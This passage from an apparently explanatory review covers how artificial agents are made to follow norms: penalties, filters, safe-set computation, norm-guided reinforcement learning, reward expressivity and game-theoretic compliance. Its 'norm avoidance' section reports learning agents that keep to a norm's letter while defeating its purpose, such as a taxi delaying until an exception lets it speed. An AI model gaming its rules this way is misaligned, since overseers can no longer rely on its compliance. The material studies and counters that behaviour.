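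utility of a plan = total value of the goals it achieves − total cost of the norms it violates

Their example is a software agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock costs 5, and failing to stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison costs 10. The program found three kinds of plan:

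| Plan | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only, no violations | 25 | 25 |
| Hospital and camp, shelter norm broken twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 | 33 |
| Hospital and camp, no violations | 25 + 18 | 43 |

The agent chooses the third plan, which achieves both goals and breaks no norms. If that plan were unavailable, it would choose the second, whereas a filter would select the first. The second plan breaks the same norm twice with a single shelter, because each detection of a shock activates the prohibition again. The agent would give up the camp only if the penalty were above 9 per violation, since 43 − 2 × 9 = 25.

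The plans depend on details of the model as well as on the penalties. A norm comes into force only when the agent performs a particular action, here testing for poison, so an agent that never tests the water has no duty to shut it off and incurs no penalty. A goal also counts as achieved if its conditions hold at a single moment, so the hospital needs water, medicines and medics together only once. An agent that had found poison could leave the water on until the medicines arrived, accept the penalty of 10, and still gain 15 from a hospital with poisoned water. The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers do not represent what the people affected would care about.

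Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use penalties without adding them to the value of a goal. Their main example is a self-driving car in a small town. Each traffic violation carries between 1 and 3 points, with more for driving 20 mph over the limit than for 8 mph over. In non-emergency mode, the car minimises its penalty points and uses travel time to break ties. In emergency mode, it minimises travel time and uses penalties to break ties. Both modes are lexicographic, but only the non-emergency mode puts the norms first.

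On one route, the non-emergency car takes 67 units of time, stops for a school bus and incurs no points. The emergency car takes 30 units, drives at up to 85 mph, ignores a "Do not enter" sign and incurs 15 points. An agent that added time and points together would choose the faster option only if one point counted for less than about 2.5 units of time. The emergency car does not weigh points against time, so it would accept the 15 points to save a single unit.

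For the same reason, no penalty can protect pedestrians in emergency mode. Whether failing to stop for them carried 50 penalty points or 50,000, the car would drive on whenever stopping took longer. Tummala and Inclezan therefore mark violations that could harm people and exclude every plan that contains one. In a test where pedestrians were crossing its route, the emergency car broke the speed limit but stopped for them. With an earlier program by Harders and Inclezan, which looked only for the shortest plan when it was allowed to break rules, the car drove straight on.

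The tests covered 14 scenarios in a building with locked doors and fires, and 13 in the town. In the building, the new program took less than half a second per scenario, while the older one took two to four seconds. The new program was slower in the town because it also had to choose a speed for every stretch of road. With six possible speeds, it took about four to five seconds in most scenarios, and with eleven it took 12 to 19 seconds. Tummala and Inclezan chose the penalties themselves to illustrate the method, and say that in practice experts in ethics and traffic regulation would have to set them.

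They also describe a mode in which the car must arrive by a deadline with as few penalty points as possible. Here the goal filters the plans and the norms rank them, which is the reverse of a DALMAS. If every available plan would harm somebody, the strict ban would leave the car with no plan. For such cases, they suggest replacing the ban with an instruction to minimise the harm, ranked ahead of both time and the other penalties.

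## What changes when an agent plans ahead or learns?

If a filter checks one move at a time, an agent can make only permitted moves and still reach a state where every action available to it violates a norm. The waste robot with neighbours to its west and south was stuck because another robot had moved, but an agent can also get stuck through its own choices.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, consider a rescue robot that searches a building room by room. It joins a team whose norm is that a searcher must report a room as surveyed before going to another. Their mechanism works on top of the robot's existing program. It blocks moves that the norms forbid, and it can also trigger an action that the norms require, such as sending the report, even if the robot's own program would not have chosen it.

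They prove that every run satisfies the norms, but this is partly because the robot stops whenever every possible next step would violate one. A robot that never did anything would also satisfy them, so they call this weak compliance. Under strong compliance, a run may not end in a state where the norms call for an action that the robot cannot perform or that the norms also forbid. Their mechanism does not guarantee strong compliance, and they leave for future work the question of which norms and agents produce such dead ends.

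Another approach applies norms to whole plans. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, translates norms into temporal restrictions on a plan, so that they guide the planner while it searches.

### Finding the states where compliance can continue

Suppose a cleaning robot works in five hospital passages connected by one-way doors. Robots may not stop in the passages or enter the isolation ward.

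| Passage | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| A | to B or C |
| B | to A or D |
| C | to D |
| D | to E |
| E | none, because the only exit leads into the isolation ward |

A robot that goes from A to C can make two more permitted moves before it gets stuck in E. A program that checked for three permitted moves in a row would therefore miss the problem. A designer can find all such traps by working backwards:

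1. E has no permitted move, so remove it.
2. The only permitted move from D leads to E, so remove D.
3. The only permitted move from C leads to D, so remove C.
4. A and B still lead to each other, so stop.

The robot can comply indefinitely from A and B, provided it never goes from A to C or from B to D. In general, let W₀ be the set of all states. Each round then produces a smaller set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some permitted action in s leads to a state in Wₖ}

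The procedure ends when a round removes no states. With n states, at most n rounds can remove any. The agent can keep moving among the remaining states indefinitely, but if it starts in a removed state, it eventually runs out of permitted moves, whichever ones it chooses. If a task has a natural end, the designer can keep the finished state from being removed by giving it a permitted action that changes nothing.

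The designer can then forbid every move that leaves the final set and apply the original choice rule to the remaining moves. All the looking ahead happens once, before the robot starts.

The condition is stricter when the designer does not control a second robot, because a situation where that robot moves next is safe only if all its possible moves lead to safe situations. The number of situations also grows quickly as robots are added. Three waste robots on a ten-by-ten grid have 970,200 possible placements, or about 2.9 million situations once we include whose turn it is. With four robots, there are about 376 million. The designer can ignore the waste, because the norms concern only the robots' positions.

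If an action has several possible outcomes, the agent can rely on it only if all of them are safe. This requirement could rule out nearly every action, as with a one-step filter, so the designer has to work with probabilities.

### Learning from rewards

A Markov decision process is a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

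A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The vacuum-cleaning robot that weighed puddles against broken glass used such a model, with γ = 0.99. Its designers gave it all the probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent can start without these probabilities and learn a policy by trial and error.

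A common method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it performs action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the action leads to state s′ with reward R, the agent updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the current estimate is 10, the step gives a reward of −1, the highest estimate in the next state is 20, α is 0.05 and γ is 0.99. The updated estimate should move towards −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8, so the agent raises its estimate by 5% of the difference, to 10.44.

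An agent with good Q-values can account for the distant future by looking only one move ahead, because each move's value already includes the rewards expected later. But this process must also include the norms.

### Four ways to add norms to a learning agent

Shielding removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses. Alcaraz describes a design by Neufeld and colleagues in which a supervisor receives the agent's observations, works out which actions are legal and passes only those to the learner. This is the DALMAS filter with learned preferences, and it prevents immediate violations even during training. However, a legal action may make a later violation unavoidable. A shield can prevent this by also blocking every move out of the safe set, but it then needs a reliable model of where each action leads. If no legal action exists, the learner has no good basis for choosing among the illegal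 ones, because it has learned to predict only rewards.

**Limits on expected violations.** The designer can instead set a limit on the expected number of violations and let the agent maximise its reward within that limit. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so an agent with a limit of 0.1 could commit one violation in every tenth run, or ten in every hundredth. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the agent has only two policies, one that earns 10 without a violation and one that earns 20 but always commits one violation. The agent does best by tossing a coin between them at the start of each run. Its expected reward is then 15, and it stays within the limit even though it breaks a norm in about half its runs.

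**Restraining bolts.** Some norms concern the order of events, such as the rescue team's rule about reporting a room before leaving it. A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls robots in the *Star Wars* films, tracks such a rule with a small automaton, which for the rescue robot could have the states "nothing to report", "report due" and "rule broken". The learner receives the automaton's state as part of its own, along with extra rewards for keeping the rule or penalties for breaking it. It can then learn that leaving a room lowers its reward only when a report is due. But the learner still maximises its total reward, so it will break the rule if the task reward for doing so is large enough, just as with one-step penalties.

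**Compliance before reward.** Neufeld's norm-guided agent learns two separate values for each action. Q_R is the expected future reward, and Q_V is the expected number of future violations, counted negatively so that zero is best. The agent chooses lexicographically, keeping the actions with the highest Q_V and then taking the one with the highest Q_R. According to Alcaraz, if violations are not discounted, the agent converges to a policy that earns the most reward among those that minimise violations. Discounting would weaken this result, since at γ = 0.99 a violation a hundred steps away counts only 0.37 times as much as one now. The agent can always choose an action, even when every action breaks a norm, but it learns what a violation is by committing some.

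| Method | What counts as compliant | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | every action is legal when the agent performs it | no immediate violation while a legal action exists |
| Limit on expected violations | the average stays within the limit | nothing about any single run |
| Restraining bolt | the whole run satisfies the temporal rule | the highest combined reward, and so compliance only if the extra reward is large enough |
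| Compliance before reward | the policy has the fewest expected violations | the best-paid policy of this kind, once learning has converged |

These guarantees also assume that the program recognises violations correctly. One variant of Neufeld's agent first discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, and Alcaraz points out that the choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary.

### A learning agent with an argumentation-based supervisor

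Alcaraz combines Neufeld's agent with a supervisor derived from Jiminy, the adviser that represents stakeholders with avatars. The resulting architecture is called π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a policy. In the main example, the agent is an autonomous taxi, and the stakeholders are the taxi company and the police.

After each action, the program extracts facts from the new state, such as "on the road" or "in the city", and the avatars turn these into arguments. The supervisor examines each norm separately and treats it as one of the arguments. Suppose the taxi stops on a city road beside a nearly empty car park. The company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt from the ban on stopping, which attacks the norm. The police avatar argues that there is a parking place nearby, which attacks the exemption. Because the norm survives and the taxi has not complied with it, the learner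 receives a violation signal of −1.

Jiminy approves actions in advance, whereas this supervisor judges the results of actions during training, so the taxi can learn which harmless-looking actions lead to violations later. The company can also remove the avatars from the finished taxi, which protects the stakeholders' confidential information, and reconnect them if investigators need to examine an accident. In a test with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, the program took an average of 6 milliseconds to find the surviving arguments.

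After training, the taxi uses its two learned values to choose what to do. In this invented case, a customer is waiting at the roadside near a parking place.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive to the parking place at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Two actions have no expected violations, and the taxi picks the better paid of them, driving at 50 km/h.

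### Strict priority and imprecise values

The strict rule compares rewards only when actions tie on violations, and learned values rarely tie exactly. Suppose two actions are equally safe, but after finite training the agent estimates 0.001 violations for one and 0.002 for the other. It will pick the first even if the second brings ten times the reward.

Alcaraz therefore proposes δ-lexicographic selection. The agent keeps every action whose Q_V is within a margin δ of the best, then chooses among them by reward. Three actions from the thesis show how much the choice depends on δ.

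| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward | Chosen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | δ = 0 |
| b | 1 | 20 | δ = 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 | δ = 0.3 |

With δ = 0, the rule is the strict one. A small margin allows for errors in the estimates, but it also lets the agent accept real violations in return for reward. With δ = 0.3, the agent picks c because it brings more reward than a, even though c's risk of a violation may be real.

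The margin also applies afresh to every choice, so expected violations can add up over a run, as small risks do under a threshold.

Alcaraz suggests that the program could instead set the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. With 10%, the margin in the example is 0.1, so the agent chooses a. But suppose we add a fourth action with ten expected violations and no reward. The gap grows to 10 and the margin to 1, so the agent switches to b. It now accepts more expected violations because of an action it would never choose, which also violates contraction consistency.

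### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the strict and the tolerant agent as taxi drivers in a ten-by-ten grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi moves in one of four directions, slowly or fast, and the agent receives a reward of 100 for taking a passenger to a building. Each slow move carries a penalty of 1 and each fast move a penalty of 0.5. One passenger waits on the road, and another can be picked up at a parking spot for an extra penalty of 5.

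Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The ban on speeding does not apply to a taxi that is running late, and the program counts a taxi as late if it has a passenger in the evening. The ban on stopping does not apply to taxis unless they are off duty or near a parking spot.

Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop processor. Throughout training, the agent chose a random action at least 10% of the time to explore. Alcaraz then observed a separate run in which the agent followed its learned policy.

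| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | the basic version | a reward of 77, where the most possible without a violation is 79 |
| Taxi-B | no time cost until the taxi has a passenger, and a reward of 50 for a pick-up | the highest possible reward without a violation, 140.5 |
| Taxi-C | the exception for speeding is cancelled at random, with a probability of 10% | the agent kept to the limit when the exception was cancelled |
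| Taxi-D | a short cut crosses one pavement square | the strict agent avoided it, and the tolerant agent (δ = 1) took it, for a higher reward and one violation |

The agent misses two points in Taxi-A because it sees the time only in blocks of five steps. It cannot tell exactly when morning will end, so it takes a step back instead of collecting its passenger.

In Taxi-B, the average reward fell early in training as violations became rarer. The agent first found the passenger on the road, then learned to leave that passenger alone, and only later found the one at the parking spot. Taxi-C represents a human operator overriding an exception. The architecture supports this by letting people switch individual norms on or off.

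The experiments show that the parts work together in a small world where the designer supplied the facts and norms. They compare only two versions of the same agent, so they do not show that it does better than an agent with a shield or a well-chosen penalty.

### Norm avoidance

The perfect score in Taxi-B came from odd behaviour. Instead of hurrying to its passenger, the taxi waited until evening because a taxi with a passenger may drive fast then. This broke no norm, but it made the taxi late.

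Alcaraz uses the term *norm avoidance* for cases where an agent formally adheres to a norm but circumvents its purpose, for example by bringing about an exception. Neufeld and colleagues had seen something similar in a version of Pac-Man where the player may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost beside it, in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earned points, the player had a reason to seek out orange ghosts. As a human example, Alcaraz mentions reports that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly so that they could go outside.

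The waste robots' norms have a similar gap, because a robot that may not approach another directly can still enter the other robot's zone at a corner. A robot that looks only one step ahead would find this route only by accident. An agent that plans or learns will tend to find it whenever it is advantageous, so loopholes in the norms matter more as agents' foresight improves.

A designer could try to write the exceptions more carefully, but Alcaraz doubts that this is enough, given how often flaws in software have gone unnoticed. His alternative is to make the agent keep track of whether it caused an exception itself. The thesis accepts two excuses for using one:

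- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent could not reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The agent caused the exception while properly pursuing another goal, which it could not have reached otherwise.

Read literally, the formal definition requires both excuses at once, but the explanation that follows it treats either as sufficient.

To apply this idea, the agent also learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to an exception. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. For example, an autonomous tram may be allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. If it waits at a stop to collect more passengers when it could have left on time, it is responsible for being late.

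Alcaraz proposes three orderings, all of which minimise actual violations first. The simplest, Lex, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent caused itself, and considers reward last. It should make the tram leave on time. But suppose an obstacle blocks a road, and an exception therefore allows an autonomous car to drive on the pavement. Because the car did not put the obstacle there, Lex would let it take the pavement even if a longer legal route exists.

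Lex-C adds two criteria before reward: how many goals the agent reaches, and how fully it complies with the norms even where exceptions apply. With these criteria, the car should take the detour.

Lex-O is meant for agents that had another good reason for their actions. Suppose a household's energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a local pool. Taking less just to unlock the purchase is norm avoidance. If the agent takes less in order to share with the neighbours, Lex-O lets it buy afterwards. However, this ordering checks only whether the action also serves a goal on the designer's list, so it cannot distinguish sharing for the neighbours' sake from sharing to unlock the purchase. Unlike Lex, both Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to label the states in which each goal is achieved.

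### Norms that no reward can express

Whatever the training method, the designer has to express the norms as numbers. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some sets of policies a designer might consider acceptable, no Markov reward function makes all of those policies, and no others, optimal. They also found rankings of policies, and rankings of action sequences, that no Markov reward function can express.

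Suppose a robot passes two charging docks each day and should use exactly one. Let c₁ and c₂ be the rewards for charging at the first and second dock, and k₁ and k₂ the rewards for skipping them.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| charge, then skip | yes | c₁ + k₂ |
| skip, then charge | yes | k₁ + c₂ |
| charge at both | no | c₁ + c₂ |
| skip both | no | k₁ + k₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to c₁ + c₂ + k₁ + k₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the other two, whatever numbers the designer picks. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure. They also give the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction.

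Sometimes it helps to require only that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. If the norm prohibited only skipping both docks, no reward could make the three acceptable policies equal and better than the fourth. But a reward of 1 for charging and 0 for skipping gives these three policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, compared with 0 for skipping both. This meets the weaker requirement, although the robot would then always charge twice.

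Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They used it on random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A designer also has to know which environment the agent will work in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

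*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function exactly when it can be defined by listing one or more approved actions for each state. The set must contain every policy that uses only approved actions, and no others. Policies here include those that choose actions at random. The proof uses a reward function that gives 0 for an approved action and −1 for any other.

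This matches the permitted sets in a simple DALMAS, as long as they are never empty. Any norm that specifies what the agent may do in each state can be turned into a reward, provided the agent has no other aims. If the agent also has preferences, the designer must combine them with the norm in one number, and so must again decide how large a penalty to set. A norm that links choices in different states, like the rule about the docks, cannot be turned into a reward over those states.

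One remedy is to include more information in each state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing states resolves the counterexample. If the robot's state records whether it has already charged today, the norm becomes "charge at the second dock if and only if you skipped the first", which can be checked state by state. Hjelmblom similarly made the last action part of the state, and the automaton in a restraining bolt also adds information to the agent's state.

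The other remedy is to use several rewards without adding them together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the docks, one reward could count how often the robot charges and the other how often it skips. Only the two acceptable policies would score at least 1 on both.

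Neufeld's agent also has two scales, but this does not help with the docks because the agent uses only one for violations. Each violation signal depends on the current step, so the agent can learn the norm only if its state records whether it charged at the first dock.

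## Will agents with goals of their own obey the norms?

In the designs so far, whoever wants the norms followed also controls the agent's program or its training. A hospital that buys delivery robots from two competing suppliers has no such control. Each supplier programs its robots to make as many deliveries as possible, so they will follow the hospital's rules only if doing so helps them make more deliveries. In Odelstad and Boman's model, an agent takes the best permitted action because it cannot take any other. If robots can break a norm, the hospital has to work out whether they would still comply.

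### A norm that both agents would like to break

Suppose two robots from different suppliers share a lift. Each can cooperate by waiting its turn or defect by pushing in. The numbers are deliveries per hour, first for robot A and then for robot B.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and make one delivery each, although each could have made three if both had cooperated.

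An unbreakable ban on defection leaves each robot with only one action, so each makes three deliveries. The ban has to cover both robots, because if it covered only A, A would make no deliveries and B would make five.

A ban that robots can break changes nothing without a sanction, because the payoffs stay the same. Suppose instead that the hospital detects every violation and takes s deliveries away from any robot that defects.

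| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − s |
| **A defects** | 5 − s, 0 | 1 − s, 1 − s |

If B complies, A does better to comply when 3 > 5 − s, that is, when s > 2. If B defects, A does better to comply when 0 > 1 − s, that is, when s > 1. A sanction above 2 therefore makes compliance the better choice whatever the other robot does. Like a penalty in the agent's own ranking, the sanction must exceed the largest possible gain from a violation, but this gain now depends on what another agent does.

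A smaller sanction can be worse than none.

| Sanction | Stable outcome | Deliveries after sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both defect | 1 each |
| 0.5 | both defect | 0.5 each |
| 1.5 | one complies and the other defects | 0 and 3.5 |
| 2.5 | both comply | 3 each |

With a sanction of 0.5, the robots still push in and also incur the sanction. With a sanction of 1.5, a robot that complies while the other pushes in gets 0, but it would get −0.5 if it pushed in too, so it has no reason to change.

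The hospital also has to detect the violations. If it detects only one in four, and the suppliers care about average results, the expected sanction is s/4, so s must be greater than 8.

### A norm that sustains itself

Other norms need no sanction. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass if both keep right or both keep left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other left. Suppose passing is worth 1 to each and getting stuck is worth 0. Under a norm to keep right, a robot that expects the other to comply gets 1 by complying and 0 by breaking the norm. The rule about which side of the road to drive on works the same way.

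Game theorists call a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In the corridor, "both keep right" and "both keep left" are both equilibria, so the norm only has to settle which one the robots expect. A robot has no reason to follow the norm if the others ignore it. It can expect to do better by keeping right only if it thinks the next robot it meets is more likely than not to keep right too.

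Without a sanction, mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the lift example. A designer who proposes a norm therefore needs to know whether everyone obeying it would be an equilibrium.

### Normative system games

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, gave a general method for answering this question. They represent a multi-agent system as a set of states joined by transitions, and label each transition with the agent that causes it. Only one agent acts at a time, as in a DALMAS. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions, and it must leave at least one legal transition from every state. That transition may belong to any agent, so a particular agent may have no legal transition in some states. In a footnote, they suggest a stricter condition, in which every agent has a transition in every state.

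Their running example has two agents and one resource that they cannot share. Imagine that it is the key to a lift. Whoever has the key can keep it or hand it over, and either agent may have it at the start. Each agent has a list of goals in order of increasing importance, which Ågotnes and colleagues write as formulas in a logic of time. In words, the goals are:

| Level | What the agent can count on |
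|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 1 | It could have the key at some point. |
| 2 | Events could go in such a way that getting the key always remains possible. |
| 3 | It could reach a point from which it might keep the key forever. |
| 4 | Whatever happens, it could still get the key later. |
| 5 | It could reach a point from which it is certain to keep the key forever. |
| 6 | Whatever happens, it will get the key again and again. |
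| 7 | As in 6, and it might also keep the key forever. |
| 8 | It always has the key. |

An agent's utility is the highest level that holds from every starting state. Without norms, each agent has a utility of 4, because the other could always hand over the key but might never do so.

There are nine possible normative systems, including the empty one, and the table gives six. The other three are the second, fourth and fifth rules with the agents' roles reversed. The utilities come from the paper, and the last two columns follow from them.

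| Rule | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 | Are both better off than without norms? | Is general compliance an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Agent 1 must hand over the key | 4 | 7 | no | yes |
| Both must hand over the key | 6 | 6 | yes | no |
| Agent 1 must keep the key | 5 | 0 | no | yes |
| Agent 1 must keep the key, and agent 2 must hand it over | 8 | 0 | no | yes |
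| Both must keep the key | 0 | 0 | no | yes |

Ågotnes and colleagues then treat compliance as a choice. Before entering the system, each agent decides either to comply with all the norms that apply to it or to ignore them. Only the agents that comply lose their forbidden transitions. If the rule is that both must hand over the key, the choices change the agents' utilities by these amounts:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
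|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | +2, +2 | 0, +3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | +3, 0 | 0, 0 |

If agent 1 hands over the key and agent 2 does not have to, agent 2 is certain to get the key and might keep it forever. Agent 2 then gains 3 levels instead of 2, so general compliance is not an equilibrium. Unlike in the lift game, an agent loses nothing by complying when the other defects, so the remaining three combinations are all equilibria, including those where one agent always hands over the key and the other does as it likes.

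A normative system is *individually rational* if every agent would be better off with everyone complying than with no norms. It is a *Nash implementation* if it forbids something and general compliance is an equilibrium. To check for equilibrium, a designer compares each agent's utility when everyone complies with its utility when it alone defects. Every agent must do at least as well by complying.

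In the example, the rule that both agents must hand over the key is the only one that makes them both better off, and also the only one that fails the equilibrium test. The test is easy to pass because an agent can be indifferent between obeying a rule and breaking it. For example, under the rule that lets agent 1 keep the key forever, agent 2 will never get the key if agent 1 starts with it. Agent 2's utility is therefore 0 whether or not it complies, so it has no incentive to break the rule.

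The values also depend on the meaning of "always". The paper's formal definition includes the present moment, so level 7, like level 8, requires the agent to have the key at all times. The published values fit only if "always" starts from the next state. Under the formal definition, an agent would reach level 6 whether it complied with the fair rule or broke it, so general compliance would be an equilibrium after all.

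The levels are only a ranking. A gain of 3 is better than a gain of 2, but the size of the difference has no meaning, so a designer cannot use these numbers to calculate how large a sanction needs to be. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that their results would still hold if goals had numerical values instead.

They also show that an agent's attitude to new norms can depend on the form of its goals. A norm only removes transitions, so events can unfold in fewer ways. If an agent's highest achieved goal must hold however events unfold, such as "no collision ever occurs", a new norm cannot undo it. If the goal only requires that something be possible, such as "I can reach the ward", a new norm might make it impossible, but lifting a norm never would. Both results assume that everyone complies.

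### How hard is it to find a stable norm?

A program can test in polynomial time whether a given normative system is individually rational and whether it is a Nash implementation, which means that the time needed does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. But the number of candidate normative systems grows exponentially with the number of transitions, because a designer could consider forbidding any set of them. A multi-agent system with 40 transitions has about 1.1 trillion such sets.

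Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether any individually rational normative system exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. The result holds even for a single agent.

The proof translates a logical puzzle into a question about norms. The puzzle asks whether a given formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. For every variable, the proof builds one transition to a state labelled "true" and another to a state labelled "false". The agent's only goal beyond the trivial one is for the norms to forbid exactly one transition of each pair and for the remaining transitions to make the formula true. A norm that benefits the agent therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

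| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an individually rational normative system exist? | NP-complete, even with one agent |
| Does a Nash implementation exist? | NP-complete, even with two agents |
| Is a given normative system Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would make every agent better off? | co-NP-complete, even with one agent |

"Co-NP-complete" means that a "no" answer is easy to check, in this case by showing a normative system that everyone prefers. With a richer logic for goals, even working out one agent's utility becomes much harder. Ågotnes and colleagues expect all three problems to become PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than co-NP-complete.

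These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that work well on the systems that designers actually build. The model also doesn't allow an agent to obey one norm and ignore another, or to change its mind after seeing what the others do, though both choices matter in practice.

### What can an agent guarantee if others do not comply?

An agent that does not know the other agents' goals may be unable to predict whether they will comply. It can still consider what it could achieve under different assumptions about their compliance. Knobbout and Dastani (2012) developed a logic for doing this in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*.

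One approach starts from alternating-time temporal logic, in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents A has a strategy that ensures φ whatever the other agents do. It adds one assumption about how far the group obeys the norms and another about how far the other agents do. A formula can then express, for example, that a robot can reach the ward without breaking a norm, even if the other robots ignore the norms.

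Some norms in this logic apply to a group. The group breaks such a norm only if all its members take the actions the norm lists. Knobbout and Dastani define seven assumptions about compliance. The strictest is that a group obeys its joint norms, its subgroups' norms and its members' individual norms. A weaker assumption is that every member obeys its individual norms, and a weaker one still is that at any moment at least one member does. Three more assumptions cover the corresponding kinds of disobedience, and the last option is to assume nothing.

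In their example, two trains stand at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one. Each can wait or go, and they choose at the same time. If both go, they crash. If both wait, nothing changes. If one goes and the other waits, both can get through. There are two norms:

- The trains may not both enter at once. This norm applies to the pair.
- Train 2 may not wait while train 1 has yet to go through. This norm applies to train 2 alone.

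| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can train 1 ensure that both get through safely, whatever train 2 does? | No. |
| Can it do so if train 2 obeys its own norm? | Yes, by waiting first and then going. |
| Can it do so if train 2 breaks its own norm? | Yes, by going at once. |
| Can train 2 ensure a safe passage while obeying its own norm, whatever train 1 does? | No, because train 1 might also go. |
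| Could the trains crash while obeying their individual norms? | Yes. |
| Could they crash while also obeying the joint norm? | No. |

Train 1 can therefore plan around a reliable violation as well as around reliable compliance, because in either case it can predict what train 2 will do. Train 2 is in a worse position. If it obeys its norm and goes, it may crash. If it breaks the norm and waits, it avoids a crash for now, but both trains may end up waiting. A designer could help by adding a norm that train 1 must wait. Train 2 could then go safely if train 1 complied.

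Knobbout and Dastani's logic compares what agents can achieve, but it does not predict what they will do because it leaves out their preferences. In return, the time to check a formula grows only polynomially with the number of transitions, the size of the set of norms and the length of the formula. They suggest adding goals as future work. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge had already studied the related question of whether a normative system remains effective when some agents break its norms.

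### Violations that an agent cannot avoid

Knobbout and Dastani also found that an agent may be unable to avoid a violation even if it never chooses a forbidden action. In their model, violations depend on the change from one state to the next, so an agent has broken a norm if the forbidden action could have produced the change that occurred.

Suppose robot 1 may not open the door of an isolation ward, and the hospital's only evidence is a sensor that detects whether the door is open. If robot 2 opens the door, the sensor gives the same reading as if robot 1 had done it. Robot 2 can therefore put robot 1 in violation, and robot 1 can do nothing to prevent it.

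Knobbout and Dastani call a set of norms *self-supporting* if agents have control over their own violations, and they distinguish three degrees of control.

| Degree | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| weak | Nobody can force others to violate a norm. |
| strong | Every agent or group always has a strategy that is certain to avoid a violation. |
| unconditional | An agent or group can avoid a violation simply by not choosing a forbidden action or combination of actions. |

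Each degree includes the ones above it. The first two differ when agents choose at the same time. In one example, agent 1 has two actions that are not forbidden, and each avoids a violation against only one of agent 2's two actions. Agent 1 has to guess what agent 2 will do, so it cannot be sure of avoiding a violation, but agent 2 cannot force one because agent 1 might guess correctly.

Better evidence would solve the hospital's problem. If a camera showed which robot had opened the door, robot 1 could avoid a violation by not opening it.

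### Enforcement as part of the game

So far, the sanction has been automatic. In practice, someone has to notice a violation and decide whether to sanction it, and an agent can try to predict that decision. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre developed a game-theoretic account in which the normative system is also a player, described as though it were an agent with beliefs, desires and goals.

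Roughly, they say that an agent has an obligation to do something under these conditions:

- The normative system has the goal that the agent do it.
- If the agent does not do it, the normative system has the goal of treating this as a violation.
- If there is a violation, the normative system has the goal of imposing a sanction.
- The agent would prefer to avoid the sanction.

They add that the normative system has no desire to impose sanctions for their own sake, so it imposes them only in response to violations. An agent considering a violation predicts how the system would respond. Breaking the norm may benefit the agent if the sanction is small, if the violation is likely to go unnoticed, or if enforcement would conflict with another of the system's goals.

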